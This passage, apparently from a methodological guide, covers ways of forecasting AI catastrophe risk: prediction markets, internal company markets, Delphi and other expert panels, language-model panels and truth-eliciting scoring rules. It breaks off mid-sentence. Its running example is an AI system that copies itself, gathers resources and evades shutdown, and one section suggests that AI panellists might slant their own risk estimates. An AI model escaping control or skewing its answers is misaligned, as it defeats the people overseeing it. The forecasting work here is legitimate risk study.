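Another remedy is to trade contracts that settle soon. The companion indicators to the running question resolve by the end of 2027. One of them asks whether an independent evaluator will report that a model copied itself, obtained resources and evaded a shutdown. If that has a 30% chance and settles in a year, traders gain by correcting any price below 28.6% or above 33.3%, which is accurate enough to be useful. But the market then prices only the indicator. To get from there to the chance of a catastrophe, the organiser needs to know how far the indicator should move that chance, and those numbers have to come from a survey or a panel. The 2023 project on cruxes found that even a good indicator would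 close only a small part of the gap between sceptics and the concerned. (Contracts that settle without any outcome avoid the wait but have problems of their own.)

Loans deal with extinction by having the sceptic give the believer $1,000 now, which the believer repays with a larger sum in ten years if humanity is still alive. Suppose both would normally value $1,000 today the same as $1,629 in ten years, which is what the bonds would pay. A believer who gives extinction a probability q sees a 1 − q chance of having to repay, so they expect to gain from any repayment below $1,629 / (1 − q). At 10%, the lower end of Hubinger's estimate, that is $1,810. A sceptic who shares the superforecasters' 0.38% would want at least $1,635. Both expect to gain from any figure in between, and the figure they agree on implies a minimum for the believer's probability.

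In practice, the signal is weak. Repaying $1,810 instead of $1,629 means an interest rate of 6.1% a year instead of 5%. A lender would want that extra point just to cover a 1% chance each year that the borrower defaults for ordinary reasons. Collateral such as a house would reduce that risk, but a believer who owns a house can borrow against it from a bank without discussing extinction. The believer also gains only by spending the money early, and many people who fear extinction still save for retirement.

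The economist Bryan Caplan made a bet of this kind in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about AI. Caplan paid $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. This is equivalent to borrowing at about 5.5% a year after inflation. Many people who don't fear AI borrow on worse terms, so the bet shows that Yudkowsky was willing to back his belief, but not much about how probable he thought it was.

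### Trading on the public platforms

Kalshi and Polymarket, the two dominant real-money platforms, now handle billions of dollars a month, but very little of that trading concerns AI. Dan Schwarz, who runs an AI forecasting company, analysed their contracts up to March 2026 in Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026). Roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume was sports betting, and over 80% of Polymarket's was on sports, cryptocurrency prices or elections. Schwarz found a few dozen contracts on which company would have the top AI model on a given date, with $25 million in volume. Traders had staked more than ten times as much on a possible US government shutdown. Some of the AI contracts were settled by Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, and Schwarz judged them too poor to help anyone make a decision. The questions on deaths and damage from AI quoted in earlier sections are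 on Manifold, which uses play money.

Traders do bet on dangers. Schwarz counted 2,821 contracts on risks such as wars, epidemics and bank failures, with $3.8 billion in total volume and a median of $82,000 each. But most of the money followed stories already in the news. Kalshi's contracts on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations averaged only $8,000 and had several bad misses. A week before the Omicron variant hit, traders in one of them put the chance that German cases would exceed a certain level at 3%, and cases did exceed it. That miss alone proves little, since 3% events do sometimes happen. Schwarz concludes more broadly that these markets can monitor a known risk but not detect a new one, because they need a large public story to attract traders. An AI system's escape would not provide such a story if nobody reported it.

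Thin trading probably harms AI risk contracts more than most others. Schwarz found that contracts lasting 90 days or more were more accurate when trading volume was higher, but found no significant link in shorter ones. AI is also hard to forecast. Schwarz told Collier, in *Behind the scenes*, that the best forecasts on the future of AI are not much better than chance, while those on the economy come much closer to perfect. The people with the best information mostly have to stay out, since trading on company secrets can get them fired, as happened to an OpenAI employee in 2026. Readers should therefore check the volume, the payout date and the gap between the best offers to buy and sell before treating a price on an AI danger as a probability.

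### Markets inside companies

A company can run a market for its own staff, which lets insiders trade on what they know without making it public. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) studied three of the largest such markets, at Google, Ford and the materials company Koch Industries.

| Company | Who could trade | Main subjects | Trades per person | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
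| Google | All employees | Whether the company would meet its quarterly goals | 48 | Raffle with $10,000 in prizes each quarter |
| Ford | Staff in relevant departments | Weekly car sales, popularity of new features | 10 | Raffle for several $100 gift certificates |
| Koch | 58 invited staff, of whom 57 traded | Commodity prices, the economy, politics | 220 | Public recognition |

Market prices beat the experts' forecasts at all three companies. At Ford, which had professional sales forecasters, the market's mean squared error was 25% lower than theirs, but the sample was small and the gap could be due to luck (p = 0.104). Senior managers also learned bad news from the markets. Google had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for a new project, and traders kept betting that it would fail again. One of Google's senior executives discussed these prices at a company meeting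 and changed the plans for the job, and Google filled it that quarter. An AI company could similarly learn from a market that its staff expect it to miss a safety deadline.

The best-known weakness of company prediction markets is that traders are too optimistic about their employer. Google's traders overestimated the chance of outcomes that were good for Google, and Ford's overestimated how many new features customers would like. At Google, people working on a project and their friends made about 10% of the trades and tended to bet on success. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that new hires tended to be optimistic and that optimism was stronger on days when Google's share price rose. In a market on AI incidents, the same bias would lead traders to underestimate the chance of accidents. This would be a particular worry at a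 company that hires quickly or is about to sell shares.

Experienced traders corrected much of this. Cowgill and Zitzewitz report that long-serving engineers at Google's headquarters were less optimistic than other traders and made more money, and that the biases at Google and in Ford's sales markets had disappeared by the end of the study period. An AI company should therefore run its market on ordinary questions for several quarters before relying on its prices for safety questions. It should also keep prizes proportional to winnings, as Google's raffle did, because a single prize for the top trader encourages people to gamble on long shots.

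Google has the clearest example of an internal prediction market at a leading AI developer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* recounts that its first market, Prophit, wound down after its founders left, and that employees started a second, Gleangen, in 2020. Any employee can write a question on Gleangen. Most of its contents are secret because they concern Google's plans, so outsiders cannot see whether staff trade on the safety of Google's own models, or at what prices.

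Secrecy limits who can see a market and who can trade on it. Google kept some projects off its first market because every employee had access. A market on safety incidents would probably have to follow Koch and invite a small group, which also suits an automated market maker. From 2010 to 2020, US intelligence agencies ran a market for their analysts, who work under stricter secrecy than AI staff. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019) cautions against crediting the market for good results, partly because it may have attracted analysts who like forecasting and are better at it. This self-selection is useful to a company that only wants good forecasts.

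Such a market would be cheap. Suppose a company asks 40 questions a quarter, such as whether staff will need more than an hour to stop a model that is acting against instructions. It opens each question at 10%, with the liquidity parameter b set to 200. If 10% is a fair starting estimate, the expected subsidy is at most about $65 per question, or $2,600 a quarter for all 40. The most the company could lose on any one question is $461. The company settles the questions from its incident log within three months, so interest hardly affects the price.

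The company would still control the log, the invitations and the decision to publish. If a price jumped from 10% to 60% in an afternoon, outsiders could tell that something had happened, so the company is unlikely to show them live prices. It could give an outside auditor the full record of prices and outcomes a year later. By then most of the secrets would no longer be sensitive, and the auditor could check whether staff had predicted the incidents.

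## Running a Delphi panel or another structured expert panel

Structured panels collect people's reasons as well as their judgments, whereas a market price shows only what traders will stake on a belief. Panels can also work with a dozen knowledgeable people instead of a crowd of traders. Their main drawback is that they are slow. According to *Scalable Delphi*, a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour.

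### Three procedures

**Classic Delphi**, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, keeps the panellists apart. To put the running question to a Delphi panel (whether an AI system will escape its developer's control and cause serious harm by the end of 2029), the organiser would:

1. Send each panellist the question, its resolution criteria and a briefing on the evidence, such as published incidents.
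2. Collect a probability and a written reason from each panellist in private.
3. Remove the names and send everyone a summary of the spread, the main arguments and the reasoning behind the outlying answers.
4. Ask everyone to answer again, still in private.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then report the final median and the spread around it.

It is better to fix the number of rounds in advance than to stop when the answers converge, as some organisers do. A facilitator who can always add a round can keep going until people agree.

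A variant called the Policy Delphi maps disagreement instead of seeking consensus. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) used it to study the future of AI regulation in the EU. Of the 203 experts invited, 22 answered the first round, 19 answered the second, and only 12 answered both. The study let newcomers join in the second round and did not show the panel the full first-round results. These choices are reasonable for collecting policy options, but they made it impossible to measure how opinions changed.

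**The IDEA protocol** (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) replaces the long exchange of summaries with one conversation. Panellists study the question and make a private estimate. They then see one another's estimates, discuss them with a facilitator to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and make a second private estimate. They don't have to agree, and the organiser averages the second estimates.

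For each quantity, IDEA panellists answer four questions: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the two limits. Thinking about both extremes first helps to counter overconfidence. Since everyone chooses their own confidence level, the organiser then stretches or shrinks the intervals to a common one:

lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C

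upper limit = B + (U − B) × S/C

Here L and U are the panellist's lowest and highest values, B is their best guess, C is their stated confidence and S is the common level. Suppose an expert thinks that between 10 and 40 of every 100 criminal groups with a certain AI model could build working malware, gives 20 as a best guess, and is 60% confident in that interval. At a common level of 90%, the interval becomes 5 to 50.

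The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the **classical model**, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The organiser knows the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts do not. For every question, each expert gives three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

These three values divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth should fall in those ranges about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Let p₁ to p₄ stand for these expected shares, s₁ to s₄ for the shares that actually occur, and N for the number of test questions. The gap between expected and actual shares is

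D = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

and the calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least 2 × N × D. In words, it is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that luck is a poor excuse.

Someone could be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide intervals, so the model also scores information:

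information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the share of the question's whole plausible span that range i covers. The organiser averages this over the questions. An expert who spreads their probability evenly over the span scores 0, and narrower intervals score higher. The expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, and it drops to zero if calibration falls below a cutoff.

Three invented experts each answer 20 test questions. The information scores assume that the experts' intervals, on a scale from 0 to 100, are typical of all their answers.

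| Expert | Typical values for 5%, 50%, 95% | Truths in each range | Calibration | Information | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 40, 80 | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 61% |
| B | 25, 40, 60 | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 39% |
| C | 30, 35, 40 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 1.76 | 0.1% |

C gives by far the narrowest intervals, but half the true answers fall outside them, so C gets almost no weight. If A, B and C put the running question at 3%, 6% and 20%, a plain average gives 9.7% and the weighted average gives 4.2%. Whether the lower figure is better depends on whether C's overconfidence on the test questions is a sign that C is also unreliable about AI systems escaping.

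### How accurate structured panels are

The standard review of Delphi is Gene Rowe and George Wright's *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi outperformed a simple average of people's separate answers in 12 studies, did worse in two and tied in two. It outperformed ordinary group discussion in five studies, did worse in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured methods. They also warned that the typical laboratory version differed from the original in important ways, including the panelists' level of expertise. The review is good evidence that some structure helps, but weaker evidence about panels of specialists.

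Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong tested four methods in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets on an estimation task* (2011). In a nominal group, people write down their estimates, discuss them in person, then estimate again privately. The researchers divided 227 participants into 11 groups per method, with about five people in each group, and asked ten factual questions whose answers were percentages. Overall, the four methods did not differ significantly in accuracy. On individual questions, Delphi beat face-to-face meetings twice and matched them eight times, while prediction markets never beat the meetings and did worse on three questions. Of the three structured methods, only Delphi clearly improved on a simple average of the participants' initial estimates.

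The participants' opinions of the methods did not match the methods' accuracy. They preferred the methods in which they met in person, and rated the markets as the least satisfying and the most difficult. This matters to an organiser who needs busy experts to return for several rounds. But we can learn little about insiders from the experiment, because its questions did not require anyone to combine information that different people held. Five traders are also too few for a fair test of a market.

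The evidence on performance weighting is more disputed. If an organiser uses the same test questions to choose the weights and to judge the result, the weighted panel has an unfair advantage. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), Abigail Colson and Cooke avoided this by setting weights using 80% of the test questions in each of 33 professional studies and scoring the combined answers on the rest. On a score that multiplies calibration by information, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur about 1 time in 1,000.

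Performance weights did better because they gave much narrower distributions, about twice as informative as those from equal weights, though their calibration on the held-out questions was somewhat worse. In an earlier test, published in 2008, Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Narrower but slightly less reliable estimates are not clearly preferable for a decision about AI catastrophe, where false confidence may be the most harmful mistake. An organiser who uses test questions should publish the equal-weight result too.

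### Telling learning from conformity

Panellists' answers usually move closer together between rounds. This may be because they learned something, or because they don't want to be outliers. Anonymity removes the pressure to defer to senior panellists, but not the pressure to conform to the group's answer. In a Delphi study published in 1971, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant falsely told participants that the panel had rated a particular goal highly. The participants, who had initially rated it low, then rated it above average.

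The direction of movement is one clue to whether panellists responded to arguments or merely conformed. Suppose five panellists start at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40% on the running question and finish at 3%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 10%. The median is still 5%, and the other estimates have moved towards it. The same pattern would appear if panellists had moved towards the median without reading any arguments. Suppose instead that the panellist at 2% points out that a concealed escape resolves no, and the panel finishes at 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 5%. The median has moved from 5% to that panellist's 2%, which conformity alone can't explain.

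The organiser can get stronger evidence from a small experiment within the panel, showing a random half only the written reasons and the other half the reasons plus everyone's numbers. Any extra convergence in the second group comes from the numbers. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright found that people who received reasons changed their forecasts less than people who received only statistics, but the changes they made tended to be improvements.

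Reading the panellists' explanations is not enough to detect conformity. *Scalable Delphi* compares the rounds of a human panel that Barrett and colleagues ran on ransomware. The spread of the estimates fell by about a quarter after the first round, but the experts rarely mentioned the panel's average in their explanations.

Experts can reasonably move towards the group's average, because the average is usually more accurate than one expert's answer. But this makes the final spread a bad measure of uncertainty, since each answer has been influenced by the others. Organisers should publish both the first-round and final spreads, and use the first-round spread to measure how much the experts disagree.

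### The MIT study

Saeri and colleagues ran the three rounds of their Delphi study in September, October and November 2025. To qualify, people needed two years in a relevant role or at least three substantive research contributions. The team emailed 826 candidates, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. Other participants came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be more worried than other experts.

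Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ran from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain. The rubric for the five levels of severity covers ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
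| Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

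Saeri and colleagues' rubric has no level for a loss of $50 billion. They created this gap after testing the rubric on six experts, who thought the original $10 billion threshold for "catastrophic" was too low because some risks already cost more than that each year. "Severe" covers everything from about a hundred deaths to a million, so an expert who expects 200 deaths and one who expects 900,000 would choose the same level. The rubric is better for comparing 24 risks than for estimating any one of them.

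In the second and third rounds, the experts saw charts of the panel's answers, the comments and an AI-written summary of them. The survey form also filled in each expert's previous answers. This saved time on a very long survey, but it also made keeping an answer easier than changing it, so stable answers are weaker evidence of settled opinion than they look.

Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. That is a good rate, but this much dropout can still shift a mean. The headline results show only the panel's final distributions, not how far people's answers moved. The most useful addition would be a table comparing the first and third answers of the 214 who finished. Without it, readers can't tell whether the rounds changed the estimates much, or whether a single survey with the same rubric would have done nearly as well.

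The experts did not agree on severity. They differed most over how much probability to give to catastrophe, and Saeri and colleagues conclude that the method exposed these disagreements without resolving them. The researchers defined consensus only for ratings of who is vulnerable and who is responsible. Consensus required at least 90% of answers within one point of the median, and either 60% or 50% on the median itself (the paper's main text and supplement give different figures). By this measure the experts agreed on 81% of the items they rated "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those they rated "moderately vulnerable". The rule explains part of that gap, because a median of 5 on a five-point scale means that at least half the panel chose 5, while a median of 3 can occur when far fewer chose 3.

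Adding up the results would be a mistake. If the 18 risks to which the panel gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they all described the same few disasters, it could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the highest single risk. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures and did not ask the panel for a total. A future panel should be asked for one, because experts may want to revise their answers if they see that those answers imply an 85% chance.

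MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, omits the paper's caution that these figures only summarise beliefs. It says that 18 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability, and that most risk frameworks would call this level intolerable. Regulators who set such limits for dams and aircraft can check them against failure records and engineering models, which this panel did not have. The comparison between the two scenarios is more useful. The panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12% when the experts assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective" safeguards, although each expert had to imagine what those safeguards would be.

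The paper lists 188 authors, including panellists, and only five of the 188 belong to the core research team. Another 54 panellists are named in the acknowledgements, and some chose to remain anonymous. The published quotations have no identifiers. Offering authorship is an inexpensive way to reward busy experts, and it lets readers see who was on the panel. But it also makes it easier to match an answer to a person, especially on a risk with only 34 raters. Nine panellists said they worked for frontier AI companies. For people like them, an organiser should make anonymity the default and ask separately, after the last round, whether they want to be named.

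### From benchmark scores to cyber risk

The MIT panel judged whole categories of risk. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, instead asked experts about one step of one attack. In their scenario, criminals trick an employee of a large American company into giving them access, install malware, move through the network, and steal data or demand a ransom. The experts estimated only the chance that the criminals would successfully build and deploy the malware, assuming they had already got in and had full use of an AI model.

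The researchers used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, to describe how capable the model was. They picked five puzzles that had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours. For each one, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that were the hardest puzzle the model could solve. They started from professional forecasters' estimate of a 25% chance without AI.

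The researchers followed the IDEA protocol in a two-hour online workshop with two groups. The groups had 15 minutes for each puzzle, with seven and a half for reading and a first estimate, five for discussion and two and a half for the final answer. Of 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. The researchers excluded two experts' answers after conversations confirmed that those experts had misread the question.

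The remaining experts put the chance of success at 30–35% with the AI models of early 2025, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. The upward trend is plausible, but the figures are unreliable. *Scalable Delphi* reports that the two groups' average estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points, more than the 5–10 points the experts thought the early-2025 models added. With so few people, the result depended heavily on who took part. The shared 25% baseline also probably pulled their answers together, so the groups might have disagreed even more without it.

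*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) extended this work to whole attacks. It splits each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack. Experts estimate these quantities first without AI and then with AI models at about five levels of ability. Multiplying the quantities gives the expected damage per year.

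Suppose 20 groups make five attempts each, the three steps succeed 40%, 25% and 50% of the time, and a success costs the victim $10 million. The expected damage is

20 × 5 × (0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5) × $10 million = $50 million a year

If AI makes each step 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the damage rises by a factor of 1.4³, to about $137 million. A modest error repeated at every step compounds in the same way. Jackson and colleagues point out that most models of this kind treat the steps as independent, though an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

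The method uses IDEA's four questions for each quantity. The experts do calibration exercises beforehand, and superforecasters question their reasoning during the discussion. A computer simulation then draws thousands of combinations of values, taking each combination from a single expert, so that an expert who is pessimistic about every step stays pessimistic throughout. This gives a distribution of possible damage, not just an average. One scenario takes specialists up to a month of part-time work. To save effort, the researchers don't estimate AI's effect on any step that already succeeds more than 85% of the time.

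In one test, the researchers secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. This shows that one reviewer was paying attention, but not that the other nine probabilities were right.

This method suits cyberattacks because criminals carry them out every day, which provides a baseline. There is no "without AI" rate for an AI system escaping control. Splitting the running question into steps (the system tries to copy itself, succeeds, evades shutdown, causes $1 billion in damage) would still show where experts disagree. But multiplying the probabilities of the steps leaves out every route to disaster that nobody listed. The organiser should therefore also ask for the overall probability, and have the panel discuss any large gap between the two answers.

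### Panels of language models

A month of a specialist's time is hard to get, and *Scalable Delphi* describes using language models instead. Each of five simulated panellists plays a different character, such as a malware analyst or a former intelligence officer. They read the evidence and write estimates with reasons. Another model summarises these without attribution, and the panellists then revise.

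On the malware question, estimates from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 differed from those of the more pessimistic human group by an average of 5 points, much less than the two human groups differed from each other. Estimates from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 were higher than that group's, with a difference of 12.8 points. The models' closeness to the more pessimistic group is not very reassuring, because nobody knows which group was right.

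The models did worse on quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers, and on distant dates. When the researchers repeated a well-known study of rising sea levels, both models' median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution by 2050 under high warming was about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 for the human experts. The estimates were this low even though the original study came out before the models finished training and may have been in their training data.

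*Scalable Delphi* also reports tests against known answers. The models saw the success rates of AI agents on hacking benchmarks, with one rate missing, and estimated it. Their average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 points. Hiding the names of the agents and benchmarks made the estimates useless on two of the three benchmarks. The models were mostly using what they knew about the agents' relative strength. Filling a gap in a table of scores this way takes skill, but it is much easier than estimating how often criminals will succeed.

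Simulated experts also vary less when they run on the same model. In the ransomware study, different characters on the same model initially gave answers 2.4 points apart on average, while the same character on different models gave answers 4.8 points apart. After the summary round, the gap between characters shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Five characters on one model are therefore close to one expert answering five times, so an organiser who wants independent opinions should use several models. Even then, the stated ranges are too narrow, and on the benchmark tests they contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases.

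Jackson and colleagues raise a deeper problem of circularity, because the systems that estimate the danger are built in the same way as the systems that pose it. More capable systems might also recognise the purpose of the question and slant their answers. The circularity matters most for the running question, where the panel would be judging whether systems like itself will escape human control. Jackson and colleagues also expect policymakers to trust a simulated panel less than an equally accurate human one.

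Simulated panels are already useful for rehearsal. In the ransomware study, the models' estimates of the typical ransom were far below the human ones. Their written reasoning showed that most of the simulated panellists had multiplied the share of victims who pay (30%) by the amount they pay ($550,000), both of which were in the briefing. When the researchers reworded the question, most of the gap disappeared. Finding such an ambiguity before a human panel meets costs almost nothing, whereas an organiser who finds it afterwards may lose two of seven experts.

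### Choosing test questions before any catastrophe

The classical model works best when the test questions resemble the real one. Sea-level experts can answer test questions about measured ice loss. Nobody can write a test question about past AI catastrophes, so an organiser has to choose substitutes that resolve soon:

- How many tasks will the next model from a named developer solve in an independent evaluation?
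- How many serious AI incidents will a particular regulator record next quarter?
- In a drill, how many minutes will a company's staff need to stop an AI agent that ignores instructions?

The last especially suits insiders, since it tests whether they know how their company's controls work in practice. Murray, Barrett and colleagues also want to register predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps novice hackers, which would test one step of their own scenarios.

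Near-term test questions can identify panellists who are wildly overconfident, but not who is right about catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on near-term questions had almost no relationship with their estimates of long-run risk, so weighting panellists by their near-term accuracy may change the panel's result without improving it. If experts with similar test scores still give answers ranging from 1% to 40%, the organiser should publish the range, with the best argument for each end.

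## Rewarding honest answers when the truth will not be known in time

Test questions can reveal which panellists are overconfident, but they don't reward anyone for thinking hard about the main question. If an organiser asks for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, they can't use any scoring rule to grade the answers in time to pay panellists for good ones.

Economists and computer scientists have proposed paying people according to how their answers relate to other people's answers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 such schemes. In all of them, honesty pays only for someone who expects the others to be honest too. Lehmann concludes that there is still too little evidence to recommend any of them for science, policy or business. They would have to work better than simply asking people and paying a flat fee, which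 usually works well.

### Reciprocal scoring

In reciprocal scoring, the organiser divides forecasters with good records into two separate groups, and each forecaster earns more the closer they come to predicting the other group's median forecast. Karger, Monrad and colleagues argue in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) that this rewards honesty because skilled forecasters expect other skilled forecasters to end up near the truth, so their best estimate of the truth is also their best guess at the other group's median.

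The argument depends on forecasters expecting one another to do the work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths for the next century. They could all say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these answers wins if all three give it. But if one of the three always does the modelling and the other two know it, 500 million is the only answer they can all settle on.

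To test the method, Karger and colleagues recruited people online in June 2021 and asked them ten questions about the end of that month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups, each with five $100 prizes, and gave 17 superforecasters the same questions.

| Group | People | Who won the prizes | Median error (lower is better) | Median minutes spent |
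|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | Five people drawn at random | −0.34 | 37 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | The five closest to the outcomes | −0.53 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | The five closest to the superforecasters | −0.52 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | The five closest to the outcomes | −0.87 | 135 |

Errors are measured in standard deviations from the control group's average. Reciprocal scoring did about as well as Brier scoring (p = 0.40), and both beat the control group. On a second measure, which covered each person's whole range of forecasts, Brier scoring did slightly better (p = 0.03).

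This shows that people will work for a reward based on other people's forecasts, but the setting was favourable. Lehmann points out that participants had to predict superforecasters, whom they probably trusted more than themselves, rather than a group like their own. The superforecasters were also competing to be right about events four weeks away, which gave them a reason to forecast accurately. No group has comparable standing on human extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* nevertheless recommended the method for such questions in March 2022, and that year's persuasion tournament used it.

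Lehmann describes a 2025 study by Pavel Atanasov and others in which, on low-probability questions, scoring people against the group's combined forecast improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did.

### Peer prediction

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a different rule, peer prediction, in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). Respondents only report what they know. The organiser works out what each report implies about a colleague's report, then scores that forecast against what the colleague actually reported.

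Suppose an organiser asks a company's staff whether the company has recorded an incident in the past six months in which they needed more than an hour to stop a model. Everyone agrees beforehand that there is a 20% chance of such an incident. If there was one, 60% of staff would have heard about it, and if there wasn't, 10% would believe a false rumour that there was.

An employee who has heard of an incident should now think it 60% likely that one happened, since 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6. The chance that a random colleague also says yes is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 40%. For an employee who has heard nothing, the same calculation gives 15%. The organiser therefore treats "yes" as a 40% forecast that a colleague will say yes, treats "no" as a 15% forecast, and grades it with the Brier score against a randomly chosen colleague's answer. The employee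 who has heard of an incident expects these scores:

- answering yes: 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24
- answering no: 0.4 × 0.7225 + 0.6 × 0.0225 = 0.30

Lower scores are better, so honest answers do better. This also holds for an employee who has heard nothing, whose expected score is 0.13 for saying no and 0.19 for saying yes.

But the staff are paid the most if they all agree to deny the incident. Each of them then scores 0.0225 (lower is better), far better than the average of 0.15 they would get by answering honestly.

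Lehmann recounts a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers played a simple peer prediction game over many rounds. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, while a control group on fixed pay was more truthful. The game made cheating easy by displaying the possible earnings and repeating the same choice. Telling the truth also took no effort, which favoured fixed pay. Even so, surveying the same insiders every quarter would give them the same chance to learn to coordinate.

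The organiser also has to know the 20%, 60% and 10% in advance, and respondents have to agree with them. Nobody has reliable figures like these for incidents inside AI companies.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec of MIT designed the Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, so that the organiser doesn't need those figures. Respondents choose an answer from a fixed list and also predict what percentage of the others will choose each answer. As Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain it, an answer earns a high score if it is more common than the group predicted:

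score = ln(actual share / geometric mean of the predicted shares)

With 100 respondents, the geometric mean is the 100th root of the product of their predictions. Suppose the organiser asks 100 people whether the chance of a harmful AI escape by the end of 2029 is at least 5%.

| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| People who gave this answer | 30 | 70 |
| Share predicted by those who said yes | 30% | 70% |
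| Share predicted by those who said no | 15% | 85% |
| Geometric mean of all 100 predictions | 18.47% | 80.19% |
| Score | ln(0.30 / 0.1847) = +0.49 | ln(0.70 / 0.8019) = −0.14 |

"Yes" wins although most people said no, so the rule doesn't simply reward the majority. It encourages honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. People who answer "yes" expect 30% to agree with them and the rest of the group to guess lower, so they expect "yes" to be surprisingly common. People who answer "no" likewise expect "no" to be surprisingly common. Only one side can be right, but beforehand each expects its honest answer to score best.

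Prelec's full version also scores the predictions. In the example, the people who predicted 30% lose nothing and those who predicted 15% lose another 0.07. The scores then add up to zero, so respondents can gain only what others lose.

The proof assumes that everyone starts from the same beliefs, that people with the same opinion make the same predictions, and that the sample is large. Weaver and Prelec doubt that real surveys meet these conditions, so they tested the method by showing 133 people 72 names and terms, a third of them invented, and asking which they recognised. People competing for bonuses based on their scores claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items, even when they also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to know.

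Those participants had also heard that the scoring rewards honesty and that an MIT professor had invented it. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that most tests of the truth serum actually test that statement. The statement does make answers more honest. In another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people gave away 44% of their earnings when the donation was real but said they would give 77% when it was hypothetical. Hearing that honesty would maximise their score lowered the hypothetical figure to 47%. Better evidence for the formula comes from an experiment in which participants saw their scores without any explanation and gradually claimed fewer invented items.

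The statement isn't always true, because nobody can guarantee that the other respondents are honest. An organiser who needs insiders to trust promises of confidentiality should not start with another promise that may be false.

The truth serum also handles numerical forecasts badly because it ignores the order of the answers. In a study of long-term energy prices that Lehmann criticises, experts would have earned high scores for predicting that Australian oil prices would rise by 11–25% or by more than 50%, but a negative score for predicting a rise between those ranges.

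### Self-resolving markets

A self-resolving market pays out according to its own last forecast, so nobody has to wait for the event. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have participants arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds one and leaves. After every forecast, a random draw closes the market with a small fixed probability α. The organiser then pays people for moving the forecast towards the final participant's:

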